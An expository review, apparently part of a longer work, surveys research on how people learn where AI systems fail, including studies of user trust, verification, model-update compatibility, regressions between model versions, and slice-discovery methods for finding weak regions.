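Marvin's players repeatedly saw the same few kinds of object. A language model user, however, may ask a question unlike any she has asked before. She then has to use the model's answers to other questions to judge how likely it is to be right.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people learn where a language model fails. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

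For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, on the judgments collected so far and used it to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. In a final test, BERT scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, so people's inferences are partly predictable from the text of the questions.

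Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that a person would change her estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The perceived difficulty of the questions seems to matter too. In one example, people were unlikely to change their view of whether the model could answer a complex chemistry question after seeing it get a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to after seeing it get the colour question wrong.

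Using a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another can fail, though it would be a sensible way to judge a student. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It tracked which positions some football players had swapped but failed on a nearly identical puzzle. In each case, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

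A more capable system can do worse at the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user discovers the first model's limits and uses it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. She sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, reasonably assumes that it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she asks equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

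Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with the beliefs people would form after seeing one answer. When the researchers gave equal weight to confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When they gave 99 times as much weight to doubt about wrong answers, as someone might if mistakes could do serious harm, GPT-4 came last.

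The reversal is small. In the high-stakes comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best-scoring model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. At that weighting, the score is roughly how much people would doubt the model, on average, on questions it got wrong. People would have given every one of these models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was about to fail. The more secure finding is therefore that people learn very little from one observed answer about where any of the models will fail, though users who see dozens of answers may do better. The comparison also used beliefs predicted by BERT, not collected directly from people, and the models are several generations old.

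Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave people more information. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds then saw both true scores. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was similar to that of the human teammates, so a difference between the estimates for AI and human teammates would reflect beliefs about AI and not actual performance.

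Participants who saw no scores expected an AI teammate to get 3 more questions right per set than they did, and a human teammate only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI teammates about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed participants' estimates of a teammate's score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than a model with a single general ability, so participants learned that a teammate could be better at some topics than others.

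Participants did not learn enough, however, and their final estimates for the four topics were still closer together than the true scores. They expected an AI teammate's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true scores did not justify this. In the group with the less accurate AI teammates, average estimates fell for all four topics after the first round of scores, even though the estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. In effect, participants over-generalised from the topics where the AI had scored lower than they expected.

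A user with this view of the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses will check the strong topics too much and the weak ones too little. The experiment used one kind of task, online workers and language models from before 2023. Participants saw only a total for each set, and they might have learned more if they had been shown which answers were wrong.

### Whether people expect AI to find the same things hard

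Evidence is mixed on whether users' own sense of difficulty misleads them about where an AI system fails. Many accounts of uneven AI assume that it does. If users expect a system to fail on whatever people find hard, they will check the hard cases and miss errors in the easy ones.

Vafa and colleagues' findings fit fairly well with the idea that people judge an AI as they would judge another person, because a failure on an easy question made people doubt the model on a harder one. Kelly and colleagues' findings fit it less well. When participants thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimates for an AI teammate hardly changed. When the study compared formal models of these beliefs, the best model for other people used participants' views of their own ability and the questions' difficulty. For AI teammates, a model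 with no link to participants' own performance fit slightly better.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's use of an AI tool depends on the difficulty of the tasks it gets wrong. Each of the 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers staged one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex, and assigned participants to the six conditions at random.

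Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price each time, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the participant. A person who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time and does not mind risk should bid 30 cents.

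Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so people used the tool less when they had seen it fail more. Going from one error in ten to five lowers the expected reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants may have been slow to change their minds, but they also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could do it well.

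Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on easy diagrams would reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis, bids also differed by difficulty among people in the five-error condition who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but this result needs a new test. The researchers cite earlier experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy.

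The null result is about average use, so it doesn't show whether participants learned where the tool was weak. Suppose one person has seen it fail on simple diagrams and another on complex ones, and both have understood the pattern perfectly. The first will bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones, and the second will do the opposite. The new diagrams included two easy, four middling and two hard ones, so the two people's average bids could be nearly the same. Researchers would have to compare bids on simple and complex diagrams within each group to find out whether people learn the pattern.

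Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors as long as the pattern is clear. Nobody is surprised that a calculator can do sums no human could do but cannot hold a conversation. In their experiment, errors on simple diagrams were as easy to notice as errors on complex ones. They propose a follow-up in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, and expect such errors to reduce use of the algorithm more than errors on easy tasks do.

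On balance, people's own sense of how hard a task is seems to influence what they expect of AI, but less than it influences what they expect of other people. Kelly and colleagues' participants made a different mistake by expecting the system to be about equally good at everything.

### From a map to a decision

Knowing where an algorithm fails helps only if the user acts on that knowledge, and she also has to know how accurate she is herself. In the second of a series of laboratory experiments, 162 psychology students in Sydney judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, and could ask an algorithm for a recommendation. The experimenters told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. The students were right about 95% of the time on the easy displays, but their unaided guesses on the hard ones were slightly better than chance.

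Participants learned to ask for help more often on hard displays, requesting a recommendation on 30% to 40% of them and on about 8% of the easy ones. Those who had practised on hard displays beforehand asked more often. The practice did not make them noticeably better at the task, but it may have shown them how poorly they did it.

The students still asked for the algorithm's advice too rarely. They were right on 61% of the hard displays, and would have been right on about 70% if they had always followed the algorithm. The experimenters suggest that some students wanted to get better at the task and treated the algorithm as a last resort. The students also had a simpler task than learning where an algorithm is reliable, because this algorithm's accuracy was the same everywhere and only their own varied.

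Experience in a job should help people see when an algorithm is wrong, but it may also make them less willing to accept its advice when it is right. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects among 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The workers handled requests for help with problems such as server faults and lost passwords. Normally they searched more than 7,000 sets of instructions for the right one. A new tool suggested the most likely sets and carried out the one the worker chose, after the worker had checked settings such as the server address. Each worker was meant to solve four problems by hand and nearly identical versions of them with the tool.

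The tool made no significant difference to the average worker. Only people with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with it. The most experienced did about as well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, and the organisers made sure the list always included the correct instructions. Both the least and the most experienced workers tended to ignore correct suggestions.

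They seem to have had different reasons. Further analysis and interviews suggested that the newest workers could not tell whether a suggestion was good. The most experienced workers were best able to judge the suggestions, but believed they understood the company's systems better than the tool did. They also felt more responsible for any damage a wrong fix might cause.

That sense of responsibility makes it hard to say how much of the experts' caution was a mistake. If a worker gains 4 by accepting a right suggestion and loses 36 by accepting a wrong one, she should accept only when she is more than 90% confident. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, so an expert who expects to be blamed for a failed repair could know accurately where the tool fails and still reject most of its suggestions. More evidence of the tool's accuracy would do little to change her mind, but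 changing who is held responsible for its mistakes might.

Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and workers at different levels received different problems. They found the same pattern when they looked only at the middle level, which makes it less likely that the difference in problems explains it. The workers had an hour's training and one session of up to four hours, so the results show how people approach an unfamiliar tool, but not whether experts would have come to trust it after a year.

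People can also use a system well without learning from its mistakes, if they know what information it lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised experiment, with a sample of 4,681, on a tool for child-protection workers in an American county. Teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of the families. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be placed in foster care within two years. It calculates the score from past child-welfare records, which the workers could already look up.

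The researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could see the score. Using it was voluntary, and teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. When the score was available, teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health. They did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more of the children with high scores.

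Judging by the teams' notes, when a score was available they seemed to talk more about things it left out, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could think about what the new report meant in light of it. The improvement was concentrated in the more complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

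The workers knew that the score was based on past records, so they could predict, without ever seeing it fail, that it would miss a sudden change in a family's situation. Being able to predict this is useful in child protection, because a team that decides against an investigation may not find out for months, if ever, whether it was right. Users of a language model can less easily predict its weaknesses this way, because they rarely know what it was trained on.

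The evidence about hospital admissions comes from random assignment, so it is much stronger than the evidence about attention, which is an interpretation of the teams' notes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Legal and practical obstacles kept them from testing this with an experiment in which the algorithm made the decisions.

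### When a check leaves lasting knowledge

Checking an output can catch an error and teach the checker something she can use later. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes a model of when checking teaches. The theory covers people who use an AI assistant to help judge whether evidence supports a claim. In one example, the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The assistant says that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy that verdict, or she can ask whether the trial tested the kind of people the claim is about. The theory counts only the second as a check. Afterwards she reads a correct explanation from another source.

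In the model, people check more when they think the assistant is less reliable. Their belief about its reliability starts from what they have been told and moves towards what they see:

perceived reliability = (*κ* × stated reliability + number of verdicts seen to be right) / (*κ* + number of verdicts seen).

Here *κ* is the number of verdicts that the initial statement counts for in a user's estimate. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives this statement the weight of 10 verdicts. If she then sees 20 right verdicts in a row, her estimate rises to (9 + 20) / 30, or about 97%. Her estimate of its error rate has fallen from 10% to about 3%, so she will check less.

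Each check strengthens a user's memory of the rule she applied, even if she applied it wrongly, because the explanation corrects her. Reading the explanation without checking first adds much less. The memory fades between uses, but it lasts longer if she spreads her checks over several weeks than if she does the same number in one sitting. Trattner's boldest assumption is that a check teaches the same amount whether she doubted the assistant or the task forced her to look.

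This implies that people told that an assistant makes mistakes should judge new claims better months later than people told that it is always right, even if it makes no mistakes for either group. The warned group would check more and so get more practice. The advantage should disappear if the task requires checking, for example if people have to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict.

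Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of assumptions. Simulated users checked an average of 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they were told that it sometimes erred, although it never did, and 57% when it actually erred. Ninety days later, the warned group was typically 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the first group, and the group that had met errors was 3.6 points more accurate. Requiring a check on every claim produced a gain of 5.8 points.

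These numbers are only implications of the model, as Trattner collected no data. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Earlier research supports some parts of the model, such as the finding that people monitor a reliable machine less, but nobody has yet tested how the parts work together. One crucial test would be to show that a warning has no effect when checking is compulsory. Ruling out a difference of more than 2 percentage points would take about 530 people in each group.

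The theory also concerns remembering how to judge evidence, which is different from remembering where a particular system fails. A clerk who checks handwritten claims may get better at reading handwriting without forming a clear idea of which claims the system misreads. The model also assumes that people receive a correct explanation after every claim, whether or not they checked it. In ordinary work, a clerk who accepts an output unread usually gets no explanation, so she would learn even less from it than the model predicts.

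## Why the user's picture stays incomplete or goes out of date

Players in the Marvin game learned after every round whether the answer had been right. At work, a user usually finds out only if she checks the output or if an error comes to light later. What she learns about the system therefore depends on what she chooses to check and delegate. If she stops checking the kinds of cases she thinks are safe, or stops using the system for those she thinks are dangerous, she will keep those beliefs even if they are wrong.

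Suppose the insurance office has stopped checking its 900 ordinary claims because their error rate of 2.2% is below the break-even rate of 5%. A hospital then changes the layout of its invoices, and the error rate rises to 10%, or 90 errors a day. Half of these are overpayments, which customers don't complain about. If a third of the underpaid customers complain, the office hears about 15 errors, or 1.7% of the claims. A manager who relies on complaints will think the system has improved slightly, although a check would now save $4 on average and cost $2.

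Distrust of a system can last just as long. Suppose 100 lawyers each use a system to summarize three contracts. It gets 20% of such summaries wrong, which the lawyers would accept, but each lawyer stops using it if at least two of her three summaries are wrong. About 10 lawyers will stop because they happened to get that many errors. They have seen an error rate of at least 67%, and they won't see any more summaries that might change their minds. About half of the lawyers see no errors and overestimate the system, but they keep using it, so they can discover their mistake if they check its work.

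### How quickly a user can learn the map

Gans's informed user could see how reliable the system was on each task. Gans also models a user who has to learn this by checking. He represents her beliefs as a Gaussian process, which means that for every possible task she has a best estimate of the system's error and some doubt about that estimate, and she expects similar tasks to have similar errors. When she checks one output, she revises her estimates for similar tasks and becomes surer of them, but her beliefs about tasks she considers unrelated stay the same. Each check is noisy because tasks of the same kind vary and her evaluation may be imperfect.

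Gans starts with a user who can experiment freely and always tests the system on the task she is least sure about. Let *m* be the variance of her belief about that task, which is her worst-case uncertainty. After *t* checks,

*m* ≤ 4*σ*²*γ* / (*t* − *t*₀).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise in a single check, and *γ* is the most information that any *t* checks could provide about the whole map. The bound applies only after her first *t*₀ checks, the number she needs to bring *m* down to *σ*².

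Suppose the tasks fall into 10 groups, and she thinks she can't learn about one group from results in another. Her initial variance is 1 for each group, and *σ*² is also 1, so *t*₀ is 0. After 90 checks, nine in each group, her variance is 0.1 for every group. *γ* is about 11.5, so the bound is 4 × 11.5 / 90, or about 0.5. She has learned considerably more than the bound guarantees. With 100 groups, she would need 900 checks to reach the same variance in every group.

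Gans calls the result a speed limit on mastery, which is slightly misleading. The result is an upper bound on the user's uncertainty, so it guarantees that a user who tests systematically learns at least this fast, but doesn't rule out faster learning. It suggests slow learning only where the true uncertainty falls about as fast as the bound, as it does when the groups are unrelated.

How fast *γ* grows depends on how many ways the tasks can differ. With the Matérn kernel, a common way to model similarity, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−2*ν*/(2*ν* + *d*)</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions along which tasks vary and *ν* measures how smoothly reliability changes between them. When *ν* is 1, halving the bound takes about 3 times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension and 64 times as many if they vary along ten.

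A clerk who puts the same form through the same template every day is close to the one-dimensional case and can learn quickly where the system fails. Someone who asks an assistant for legal summaries, travel plans and computer code will learn much more slowly, because she can infer little about one task from checking another. She can learn faster by making her tasks more alike. Gans points out that users also learn to rewrite a request, split it up or add context until it resembles something the system does well.

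The bound describes how unsure a user is, not how wrong she is. Kelly and colleagues' participants expected an AI teammate's abilities in different topics to rise and fall together more than they actually did. A user with that belief would treat a good result in art history as evidence of the AI's ability in mathematics. She would quickly become more confident, but partly in wrong estimates.

The user may also be unable to test the system on the tasks where she is least sure of it, because it might fail badly on them. A hospital can try a system on old records, but it can't let the system treat patients just to see what happens. So most users will learn mainly from the work they already trust the system to do.

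### The abstention trap

Gans's more realistic user delegates a task only if her estimate of the system's error, plus a safety margin, is within her tolerance. Suppose she tolerates an error of 10 and estimates an error of 5 for some task. Her uncertainty about that estimate has a standard deviation of 3, and her margin is twice that. Her cautious estimate is therefore 11, so she does the task herself, even though she thinks the system would probably do it well enough.

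The developer then releases a better model, and the user carries her old beliefs over to it. The new model might leave the tasks she avoids as they were, or it might make all of them safe. Until she tries those tasks, which she may never do, she will see the same results either way and gain nothing from the extra improvement. Gans calls this an abstention trap.

The trap arises only if she gets feedback solely from tasks she delegates and treats tasks beyond a certain distance from her experience as unrelated to it. Release notes, a colleague's success or an occasional random audit could get her out. If she thinks distant tasks are slightly related to her own, she will learn a little about them from her experience, but Gans argues that she will still learn less the further away they are.

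Improvements close to her usual work are easier to discover. Suppose she expected an error of 6 on a task she already delegates, and a check on the new version suggests an error of 2. If she lowers her estimate for a neighbouring task by half that difference, her cautious estimate for it falls from 11 to 9 or less, and she starts to delegate that task too. Gans concludes that developers can benefit more from an improvement if it is near the edge of what people already use a system for, or if they accompany it with evidence that users will notice.

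All of this is theory, and Gans offers no data on how many users are in such a trap. If the model is right, the remedy is for the user to get observations from places where she doesn't normally look.

### Data that nobody looks at

More observations won't help a user who overlooks what those observations have in common. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied this problem among seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, attach them to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. Many had done this for about 18 years.

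In the researchers' model, attention takes effort, so a farmer attends only to what he expects to matter. If he doesn't expect pod size to matter, he cuts pods of various sizes without keeping track of which were which. He has in effect run an experiment on pod size, but he can't learn from it because he didn't record the sizes. His mistaken belief survives because he never looks at the evidence against it. His loss can therefore be many times larger than the effort of attending to pod size.

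In a survey of 489 farmers, 86% could not say what size their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Nearly all of them could state the distance between their lines. The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one trial, 65 farmers cut pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights, some outside the usual range, at two spacings.

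For the typical farmer in the first group, moving from his average pod size to the best of the three would have raised income by a predicted 7%. In the second group, the figure was 38%. The researchers estimated these gains from the trial yields and past prices, and did not measure later incomes. By contrast, the better spacing for 80% of the farmers in the second group was 15 cm, which most of them already used.

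The farmers had helped plant, weigh and harvest the trial crops, but after the trial their pod sizes did not change significantly compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the results from his own plot, with the best method highlighted. About two months later, the farmers' pods were on average 7 grams heavier than the control group's, after allowing for initial differences. The original average was about 105 grams.

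The evidence for that last effect is fairly weak, since it is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level in a stricter analysis. The change between the two follow-up surveys is statistically stronger, but farmers who received the table had also had more time to think about the trial. They knew a summary was coming and may have seen no need to work out the results themselves. The table also included a recommendation, so it did more than draw their attention to pod size. However, an average of 7 grams may understate the response, because the recommendation was bigger pods for some farmers and smaller pods for others.

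The evidence that the farmers didn't know their own pod sizes is much stronger, and users of an AI system could easily have a similar blind spot. Suppose a clerk corrects 24 errors a day, most of them on forms that contain two dates. If it never occurs to her that dates matter, she could correct these errors for years without noticing the pattern. Checking more claims would give her more examples of a pattern she isn't looking for. She would learn more from a table of her past corrections, sorted by features of the form.

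A manager can look for such blind spots by asking simple questions. Hanna and colleagues suggest asking factory managers how often someone cleans the shop floor, because their model predicts that people make mistakes on the things they know least about. A claims manager might ask her staff whether the system does worse on scanned forms than on typed ones. If nobody knows, the office's records may already contain the answer.

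Records can't show how untried options would perform, though. The larger predicted gain in the second group of farmers came from testing sizes that many of them had never used. The researchers accept that a lack of experimentation probably held the farmers back as well.

### When an update moves the errors

A user may learn exactly where a system fails, and then the developer may replace it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers consider whether an update is compatible with users' experience as well as whether it is more accurate. The workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version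 that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients with the help of an algorithm that makes 50 errors. She has learned to recognise 40 of them and accepts the other 10. A new version makes only 20 errors, but if they all involve elderly patients, for whom she trusts the algorithm, she will accept all 20. That is twice as many as she accepted before, even though the new version makes fewer errors overall.

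To test this, Bansal and colleagues had people play the Marvin game for 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. Some players got a compatible update, which removed errors without adding any. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. Other players got an incompatible update, which was just as accurate but introduced new errors. The compatible update improved players' results, while the incompatible one made them worse than if Marvin had not been updated, because players had to relearn when it made errors.

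This could easily happen with the game's payoffs. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better version could therefore earn her only about 15 cents more, which is less than the 16-cent cost of accepting one wrong answer. She might have gained from the update in a longer game. If relearning cost her 80 cents, she would need 400 rounds to earn it back.

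Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's map if the new version is right in every case where she trusts the system and the old version was right. A developer with many users can't track what each of them believes, so they also define a compatibility score that ignores beliefs:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

The old version of the doctor's algorithm was right about 950 patients, and the new version is still right about 930 of them, which gives a score of 98%. The score counts each of the 20 lost answers equally, whether or not the doctor would have accepted it. In this example, she would have accepted all 20.

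Ordinary training does nothing to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. More data improved performance in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. That increase in data is probably a bigger change than most updates to a working system, so these scores may be unusually low.

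They propose adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right).

If *λ* is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong. In their tests, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. Training the new model to imitate the old one is cruder, because the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, which would suit the doctor better than an average over everybody's patients. Developers can also keep the old version running and choose between the two answers case by case, one of several methods mentioned in *Multimodal Abstention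 That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

### Whether new versions of current models lose right answers

Gans assumes that an update never makes a system worse at any task. Under that assumption, an out-of-date picture of the system's weaknesses can make a user too cautious but not too trusting. He assumes this to isolate the problem of undiscovered improvements, and notes that otherwise people might have good reason to be slow to use a new version. Recent tests suggest that real updates often do make systems worse at some tasks.

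*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared their grades with human ones. Every version received the same instructions, in either a simple form or a more elaborate one with a list of questions to answer about each passage.

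Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised accuracy under the simple instructions from 47% to 54% on one set of queries and from 59% to 62% on another. The newer version still got 5.7% of all passages wrong that the older one had got right, which is about a tenth of the older version's correct grades. (Yu and colleagues describe their figures as shares of the correct grades, but they fit the reported accuracies only as shares of all passages.)

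The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was far more disruptive. Under the simple instructions, the newer model misgraded nearly half of the passages that the older one had graded correctly, or 28% of all passages. Under the elaborate instructions, its overall accuracy improved, but it still made new errors on 11.5% of all passages. A user who had learned when to trust the older model would have had to relearn almost everything, though how much would have depended on how she worded her prompt.

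The researchers also looked at the new errors, the grades that newer Gemini Flash models had lost under the simple instructions. In the most common type, at 31%, the model had fixed on one keyword or detail and missed what the passage was about. A reviewer used to the old version might not know to look for that. The breakdown is somewhat uncertain, because a Gemini model classified the errors and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

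Some updates changed much less. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the loss under the simple instructions was only 2.3% of passages, and some of that could be random variation. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Their measure is also strict, since it counts a grade of 2 as an error if the human gave a 3. The results cover a single task and, for the commercial models, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions.

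*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found similar losses in other kinds of work. It compared old and new versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one set of programming problems, the new version in each of five updates failed between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. In a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, the old version correctly chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey.

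Users might already be checking the answers that the old version was unsure about, but an update can also break answers that it gave with confidence and that users had good reason to trust. Sheng and Lu found that the old version's confidence did not fully account for the correct answers lost in an update, and explained less of the loss as the tasks got harder.

After an update, a user must therefore decide how much of her experience still counts. Suppose the doctor had checked 200 predictions about elderly patients and found every one right. The new version gets 20% of such predictions wrong, and she finds 4 errors in the next 20 she checks. If she weights all 220 predictions equally, as Trattner's formula does, she will estimate an error rate of about 2%, whereas counting only the new version's predictions gives the correct rate of 20%. But if the update had not affected elderly patients,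 ignoring the earlier predictions would have meant discarding 200 useful observations. She cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which situation she is in, and after 200 right answers she may no longer be checking elderly patients at all.

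## Finding weak regions and pointing users to them

A hospital that has a set of cases with known answers can count the errors a new version of the system makes on elderly patients and tell the doctor whether she can still trust it for those patients. Finding weak regions that nobody has thought of is harder. A team can search for them by grouping the system's errors and testing whether it does unusually badly on any group.

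### Collecting and grouping errors

The search for weak regions starts with a sample of outputs and the right answer to each. A random sample of the system's real work is best, because complaints and corrections come mostly from errors that people already notice. The sample should also leave out cases that the developer used for training. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding weak regions and teaching them to users. It sets this condition because a system can look better than it is when tested on its own training data.

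If the records describe each case, the team can compare error rates by feature, such as the type of form or the hospital that sent it. The number of possible groups grows quickly as features are combined. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 groups defined by one feature, 760 by two and 9,120 by three.

Sometimes the feature that matters is missing from the records. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, so they often make mistakes on patients without one. Missing a collapsed lung in an untreated patient could be fatal. But hospital records may not show whether a drain is visible in the X-ray, so nobody can sort the images by that feature.

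### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is an automated search for weak regions in data such as images, where nobody has recorded the relevant features. A slice is a group of examples that share a characteristic. Eyuboglu and colleagues propose a three-step method called Domino.

First, it turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The embedding model was trained on images paired with text, so an image and a sentence describing it also get similar lists.

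Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates which group each case belongs to. The model uses the embedding, the system's prediction and the correct answer, so cases tend to be grouped together if they look alike and the system made the same kind of mistake on them. Grouping by appearance alone might mix X-rays with and without drains, and the group's average error rate would then hide the high error rate on one kind.

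Finally, Domino looks for words whose embeddings match the group, and uses them as its description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew the weak region in advance. In some, for example, they had made one kind of image rare in the training data, and in others they had given it many wrong labels. Domino found the region in 36% of the settings and gave its exact name in 35%. Earlier methods found it in no more than 23%.

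The test scored each method only on the proposed group that best matched the known region, so a method could propose any number of meaningless groups without lowering its score. A team using slice discovery on its own system doesn't know the weak regions in advance and has to work out which of the proposed groups are real.

### False discoveries

Many of the groups may look weak only by chance. Suppose the insurance office examines 200 groups of 50 claims, and the system's true error rate is 5% in all of them. The groups will average 2.5 errors each, but seven or eight of them will probably contain at least six, an apparent error rate of 12% or more. A manager who saw only those groups would think she had found several weak regions when there were none. An automated search is even more prone to this mistake, because it can try thousands of boundaries and keep the ones that enclose the most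 errors.

The office could require stronger evidence before counting a group as weak. To keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, it could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides that 5% by the number of groups tested. A group would then need at least 10 errors to count as weak, but a group with a true error rate of 20% would have that many only 56% of the time.

Testing the suspicious groups on fresh data is usually better. If eight groups had at least six errors, the office could label 50 new claims from each, 400 in all, and keep only the groups that again had six or more. A group with a true error rate of 5% has less than a 4% chance of passing this second test, while one with a rate of 20% has a 95% chance. If all eight groups had a true rate of 5%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass. The fresh claims also give a fairer estimate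 of each group's error rate, because the office chose the groups for their high error counts in the first sample.

The team has to test the description of a group as well as the group itself. Suppose a search finds 40 claims that the system got wrong, and 36 of them come from dentists. The manager might warn her staff about dental claims, but the problem could be two-page forms, which most of those dentists used. If she checks a random sample of new dental claims and finds an error rate of 5%, the description is wrong even though it fits most of the 40 claims.

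*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret the results of slice discovery, found that when a description matched most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fit it. Users also formed different hypotheses about the same slice. A team could therefore ask several people what the images in a slice have in common and test each answer.

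### Regions where users go wrong

A weak region is only worth teaching if users are currently making the wrong decisions there. Mozannar and colleagues therefore search for regions where people would do better if they changed how they used the system. For each example, their algorithm needs the right answer, the system's answer, a person's answer without the system, and a record of whether people relied on the system when they had it. It then considers two rules for each region, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore it". The gain from a rule is

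(errors people make now) − (errors they would make if they followed the rule).

Suppose a region contains 100 images. The system is right on 60 of them, and people working alone are right on 85. If people accept the system's answer on a random half of the images, they average 27.5 errors. If they ignored the system, they would average 15, which is 12.5 fewer. But if they already ignore it in that region, teaching them to do so gains nothing, however weak the system is. A region where the system is strong can also be worth teaching, if people override it there too often.

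The algorithm represents each region as a neighbourhood in the space of embeddings. A case with embedding *e* belongs to the region if

‖*w* ∘ (*e* − *c*)‖ < *γ*,

where *c* is the centre of the region, *γ* is its radius, and *w* stretches or shrinks each dimension to give the neighbourhood its shape. (The embedding here also includes the system's answer, so a region can depend on what the system said.) The algorithm adjusts *c*, *γ* and *w* to make the gain as large as possible, with penalties for regions that are too small, too large, or too mixed for a single rule. It then adds the best region to its list, assumes that people will follow the rule there, and looks for another.

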